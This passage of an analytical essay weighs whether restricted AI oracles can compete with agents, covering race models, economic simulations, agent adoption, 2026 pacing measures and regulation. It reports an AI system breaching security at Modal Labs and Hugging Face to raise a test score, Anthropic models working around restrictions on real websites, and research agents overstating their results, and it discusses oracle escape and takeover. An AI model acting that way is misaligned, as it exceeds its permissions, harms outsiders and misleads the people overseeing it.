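Two evenly matched firms at the edge of safety earn more by pacing together than by racing together if

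effective risk > (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective risk is the constant yearly rate of disaster at which racing would have the same value as it actually does. Progress raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If all-out development by both firms raises their profits by 6% a year (α − β = 6%) and safety research moves at half their top speed (g = 0.5), racing adds 3 percentage points to their yearly profit growth. Pacing together is then better if the effective risk is above 3%.

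This gives the owner of an oracle a selfish reason for restraint. A firm that expected agents to seriously threaten its profits could do best by sticking to oracles, as long as its rival did the same. But it has to be able to see what its rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

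Armstrong and colleagues had found that information increases the danger. The two results are compatible because they assume different timing. Teams that choose only once can use information to judge when cutting corners will benefit them, whereas firms that keep adjusting their choices can use it to catch cheaters.

People may not respond to risk as the firms in the newer model do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

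Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and also tended to when they were behind, though the evidence for that was less robust. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns in exploratory analyses, after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The setback in their game also affected only the player who took the risk, while Fudenberg and Koh's disaster affects both firms. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that fear of disaster will keep developers using slow oracles, because those developers would fall behind.

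### What the 2018 paper left out

Armstrong had helped write the race model, so he knew about these pressures when he returned to oracles in 2016. In the 2018 version of their paper, Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that restricted oracles are less useful but maintain that they can still answer many useful questions.

They don't discuss rival developers, or owners who would prefer an agent. Their pessimistic assumptions are all about the machine, which may be arbitrarily intelligent and would get the most reward by escaping. They assume its owner will follow the rules.

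## What does the evidence so far say about the competitiveness objection?

The competitiveness objection is that agents are more useful than oracles, an owner can easily turn an oracle into an agent, many people have reasons to do so, and one dangerous agent could undo everyone else's caution. The most direct test would be to offer people a counterfactual or low-bandwidth oracle alongside an agent and see which they chose. Most of the evidence compares tools with agents in general, so it applies only indirectly to these two restricted designs.

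### Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much an economy would give up by using AI only as a tool. He compared a "Tool World", where AI assists people but never replaces them, with an "Agent World", where AI systems can do any job by themselves and can create more of themselves. He simulated both from 2025 to 2045 in 1,000 runs, each with a different random draw of the uncertain quantities.

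| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's GDP grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median gap of 2.6 points. By 2045 its GDP was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, though a minority of runs with explosive growth pull that average up. At the median growth rates, 4.6% for Agent World and 2% for Tool World, Agent World would be about 65% richer after 20 years.

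In the model, the two economies produce goods and services as follows:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. Suppose there is one agent for every human worker and each agent does the work of five people. The labour term is then six times as large, which multiplies output by 6^0.65, or about 3.2, even if capital and technology stay the same.

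Tools don't appear in the first equation, so an accountant with an AI assistant produces no more than one without, until new technology makes everybody more productive. Tools help only with research, where they make each human researcher count as 1.1 to 1.9 researchers, while an agent counts as 1 to 20. Sytsma attributes the gap between the two economies to the growth of both the research sector and the effective workforce, but acknowledges that Agent World's win is unsurprising because the model defines Tool World as limited by human population growth.

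The model also assumes that developers have solved alignment, so that agents do what people want and cause no disasters. An oracle's restrictions would have no purpose in such a world. The comparison therefore gives an upper estimate of the disadvantage of caution and leaves out the harm that caution is meant to prevent.

The outcome depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows, most importantly how many agents a given amount of computing hardware can run, for which Sytsma allows a thousandfold range. Tool World finished ahead in about 2% of runs, because the agents were inefficient and there was too little hardware to run many of them. Its advantage in those runs was only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

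The tools in the study are far less restricted than Armstrong's oracles. They write code, clean data and review scientific papers, with no erasures and no limit on length. But in this model, replacing them all with restricted oracles could reduce growth by at most 0.2 percentage points a year, because that is all the tools add together. Nearly all the growth lost by using only restricted oracles comes from doing without agents.

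The 0.2 figure may be too low. In the model, a tool can never double a researcher's output, but a mathematician surely gains more than that from a machine-checked proof that specialists have sought for decades. In fields where finding the answer is most of the work, the gap between tools and agents could be much smaller than in the simulations.

Sytsma also calculated that, to make up for the income lost by 2045, Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. Sytsma calls this a relatively modest threshold, given that the danger could include human extinction. For the least cautious decision-maker in the study, Tool World's income would have to be 23% higher to be as attractive as Agent World's. The same formula implies that a 10% chance of agents destroying the whole economy at the outset would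 cancel Agent World's advantage even for that decision-maker.

A company deciding whether to build agents faces a different calculation, because it would keep some of the income while other people would bear most of the risk. In the simulations, if agents can start multiplying one month earlier, the gain is worth about 5% of annual GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. A company that captured one-thousandth of this would earn $1.4 billion for each month saved.

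The study therefore supports the premise that many organisations have reasons to build agents. It is weaker evidence that agents are more useful, since it partly assumes this. It doesn't test whether owners would convert their tools, and it includes no rival companies or countries, so it can't show whether one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster.

### From predicting text to doing the work

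Events since 2022 are better evidence about conversion. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. ChatGPT was close to an ordinary oracle when OpenAI released it in November 2022. People typed questions, read the answers and decided what to do with them.

To act, such a model has to run in a loop. The model writes a line of text naming an action, such as opening a web page or running a program. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next line. Developers also train the model on jobs with many steps, so it learns to recover from mistakes and keep going. This setup is more or less the "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011, and it is now an ordinary commercial product.

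One example is Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that edits and runs programs on a user's computer. Anthropic (2025) announced in *Anthropic acquires Bun as Claude Code reaches $1B milestone* that the product's annual revenue rate had reached $1 billion six months after its general release. Customers could already ask a chatbot for code and paste it in themselves, but many evidently thought it was worth paying to skip that step.

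AI agents can also finish longer tasks than before. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. The best model then available succeeded about half the time on tasks that took a person roughly an hour. That task length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At the same rate, it would grow from an hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026.

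The length of a job matters when comparing oracles with systems that act on their own, because a person can supervise a short job step by step with little effort. If someone has to approve an action every five minutes, a one-hour job needs 12 approvals and a seven-hour job needs 84. The longer the job, the more time an owner saves by letting the system continue alone.

Progress may have sped up since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is.

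AI companies are also major users of their own agents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that in only four years, AI models went from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at leading AI developers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that are speeding up the company's research, though their performance remains uneven.

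This evidence strongly supports the premise that owners can turn a question-answering system into an agent, because several companies have done it. It also supports the premise that they have reasons to. The evidence that agents are more useful is good for programming, where a computer can test the work within seconds and the user can usually undo a mistake. It is much weaker for decisions that people make once and can't reverse.

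It also isn't evidence about a system trained under Armstrong's restrictions. A chatbot's developers never tried to stop its answers from influencing people, so they had no protection to remove. But the owner of a restricted oracle would have the same commercial reasons to add a loop, and the software to do so already exists.

### How often people still steer

People can keep directing a system after giving it the ability to act. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

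If people spent equal time on every change, taking them out of the other 12% would save 12% of their time, so a fixed team could handle at most about 1.14 times as many changes. On this estimate, agents have an advantage over supervised tools, but it is small compared with the gains in Sytsma's Agent World.

But the 88% may overstate how closely people supervise the work. Someone who writes one instruction, leaves an agent alone for six hours and then corrects a detail has steered it, but has supervised it much less closely than someone who approves each action, let alone someone who copies an oracle's answers into a program by hand. So although the figure is good evidence that people remain useful, it is weak evidence that developers could do without agents.

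DeepMind's finding also seems to conflict with METR's, but they studied different companies and measured different things, and each finding may be accurate for the company it covers. If so, the advantage from using agents in AI research varies a lot between developers, and a company that avoided agents might lose little for now.

Tests of complete research projects point the same way. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an experiment by Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a new training method. The benchmark was a recent human-designed method that the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Their write-ups overstated the results.

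Gwern considered the ability to run experiments one of an agent's main advantages over a tool. In Owen and Bye's study, that ability didn't bring the agents close to the human result. But they didn't test a version that could only answer questions, which might have done even worse. The study therefore shows that agents still have limits in open-ended research, but not that an oracle would match them.

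Agents also create problems that oracles avoid. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that an AI system, on its own initiative, breached security at Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

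The breach resembles Armstrong and O'Rourke's release model on a small scale, because the system left its test environment for the sake of a score. A system that could only answer questions would have needed a person to carry out the attack.

Anthropic reported a series of less serious incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

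That decision shows that a company can make an agent more like an oracle, as well as turn an oracle into an agent. Anthropic cut off its agents' access to the outside world when the risk seemed to outweigh the convenience. But the restriction applied to tests, not to the agents that customers pay for, and the company can restore access as easily as it removed it.

These incidents weaken the premise that developers will always prefer agents, because a system that might break into another company's computers is a liability. They also support the premise that one agent could do serious harm. Neither incident came close to a catastrophe, but in both, the system reached outsiders who hadn't agreed to take part.

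### Will developers hold back?

The *Racing to the Precipice* model predicts that bitter rivals will cut corners on safety, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model they can slow down together if the risk is high enough. Axios compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would be better off if everyone slowed down, but each has a reason to keep going. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

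In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Two months later, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

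Delaying pretraining of its next frontier Claude model had some real drawbacks for Anthropic. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead in a six-week delay.

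Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on better models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to keep AI from improving its successors faster than people can check them.

Forecasters expect these measures to gain much less time than they last. The AI Futures Project, a group that models the arrival of advanced AI, published estimates in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The next table compares these estimates with two others.

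| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
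| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year | A rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. It is small because only one training run starts late, while the rest of the company's research continues. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) similarly argue that waiting periods have a limited effect because researchers can carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results aren't an independent check on it.

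The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Under its proposal, companies would disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and a cap would then move computing power away from research on new capabilities. In one example, that research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean call their one-year estimate rough, and think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

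Auditing would also help with a problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms find it harder to slow down together if they can hide new capabilities from each other. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's assessment to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions are a sensible precaution in a race, but they make it harder for rivals to see how fast Anthropic is progressing.

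Critics thought Anthropic's offer was far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing to 50. After the second essay, he revised the 50 to 85 (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. Still, it counts against the idea that a developer will immediately lose its funding if it shows any visible restraint.

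Restricted oracles would require much more restraint than Anthropic's delay did. If each step of a long job has to wait a week for its grade, and a rival's agent can do the whole job in an afternoon, a developer with a three-month lead would lose it after about 13 steps. Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company will wait weeks, but it gives little reason to expect one to wait months on every long project.

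A developer could still adopt restricted oracles for a few sensitive jobs, and others might copy it. Amodei calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this. An oracle that looked for flaws in safety plans might spread this way, since it would slow down little of a company's other work.

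The strategy works best for a leading company, and staying in the lead puts pressure on its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei acknowledges this tension, and he considers a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. The evidence from 2026 suggests that competition leaves room for delays and precautions, but the premise that many developers have reasons to build agents still largely holds.

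### Could rules favour tools over agents?

Rules that applied to every developer would change those reasons. If none could sell agents, an oracle would only have to compete with other tools.

Several people have argued for something close to this. Sytsma cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who has emphasised that controllable tools could transform health care, climate policy and economic development without the existential risks of unlimited general AI. Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist, argues in the essay behind the Keep The Future Human campaign that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that developers should build tools that don't combine all three. A restricted oracle could be highly intelligent and know about every subject, but it would have very little autonomy, so such a rule should allow it.

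A ban on AI agents would be difficult to enforce because the same model can serve as a tool or an agent. An inspector who examined only the model might find nothing wrong, even if its owner was running it in a loop as an agent on another computer. Audits of computing power would help to find large operations, but auditors would still have to distinguish answering questions from taking actions. The ease of turning a tool into an agent also weakens voluntary restrictions on an oracle.

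Limits on a model's capabilities are easier to check, but they don't favour oracles. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to cross them until people could better understand and monitor AI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a simple version would be good, but that developers could cheat and other proposals would be better. An oracle is useful only for its predictions, whereas an agent can also improve through better software and more practice at acting. A limit on prediction alone could therefore hold back oracles more than agents.

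Existing agreements don't go nearly this far. In late September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on what they called "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as a call to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". None of these commitments would stop a company from selling agents.

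International limits were still only proposals in early December 2026. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help the two governments respond after an agent had done harm, but it would not restrict what developers in either country could build.

The lack of an agreement matters most for the premise that one careless developer is enough. Amodei says US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies gave up agents, developers elsewhere could catch up within about a year and would not be bound by the same rule. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues still see some value in the United States acting alone,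 because slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, which learn from American models and might steal American methods.
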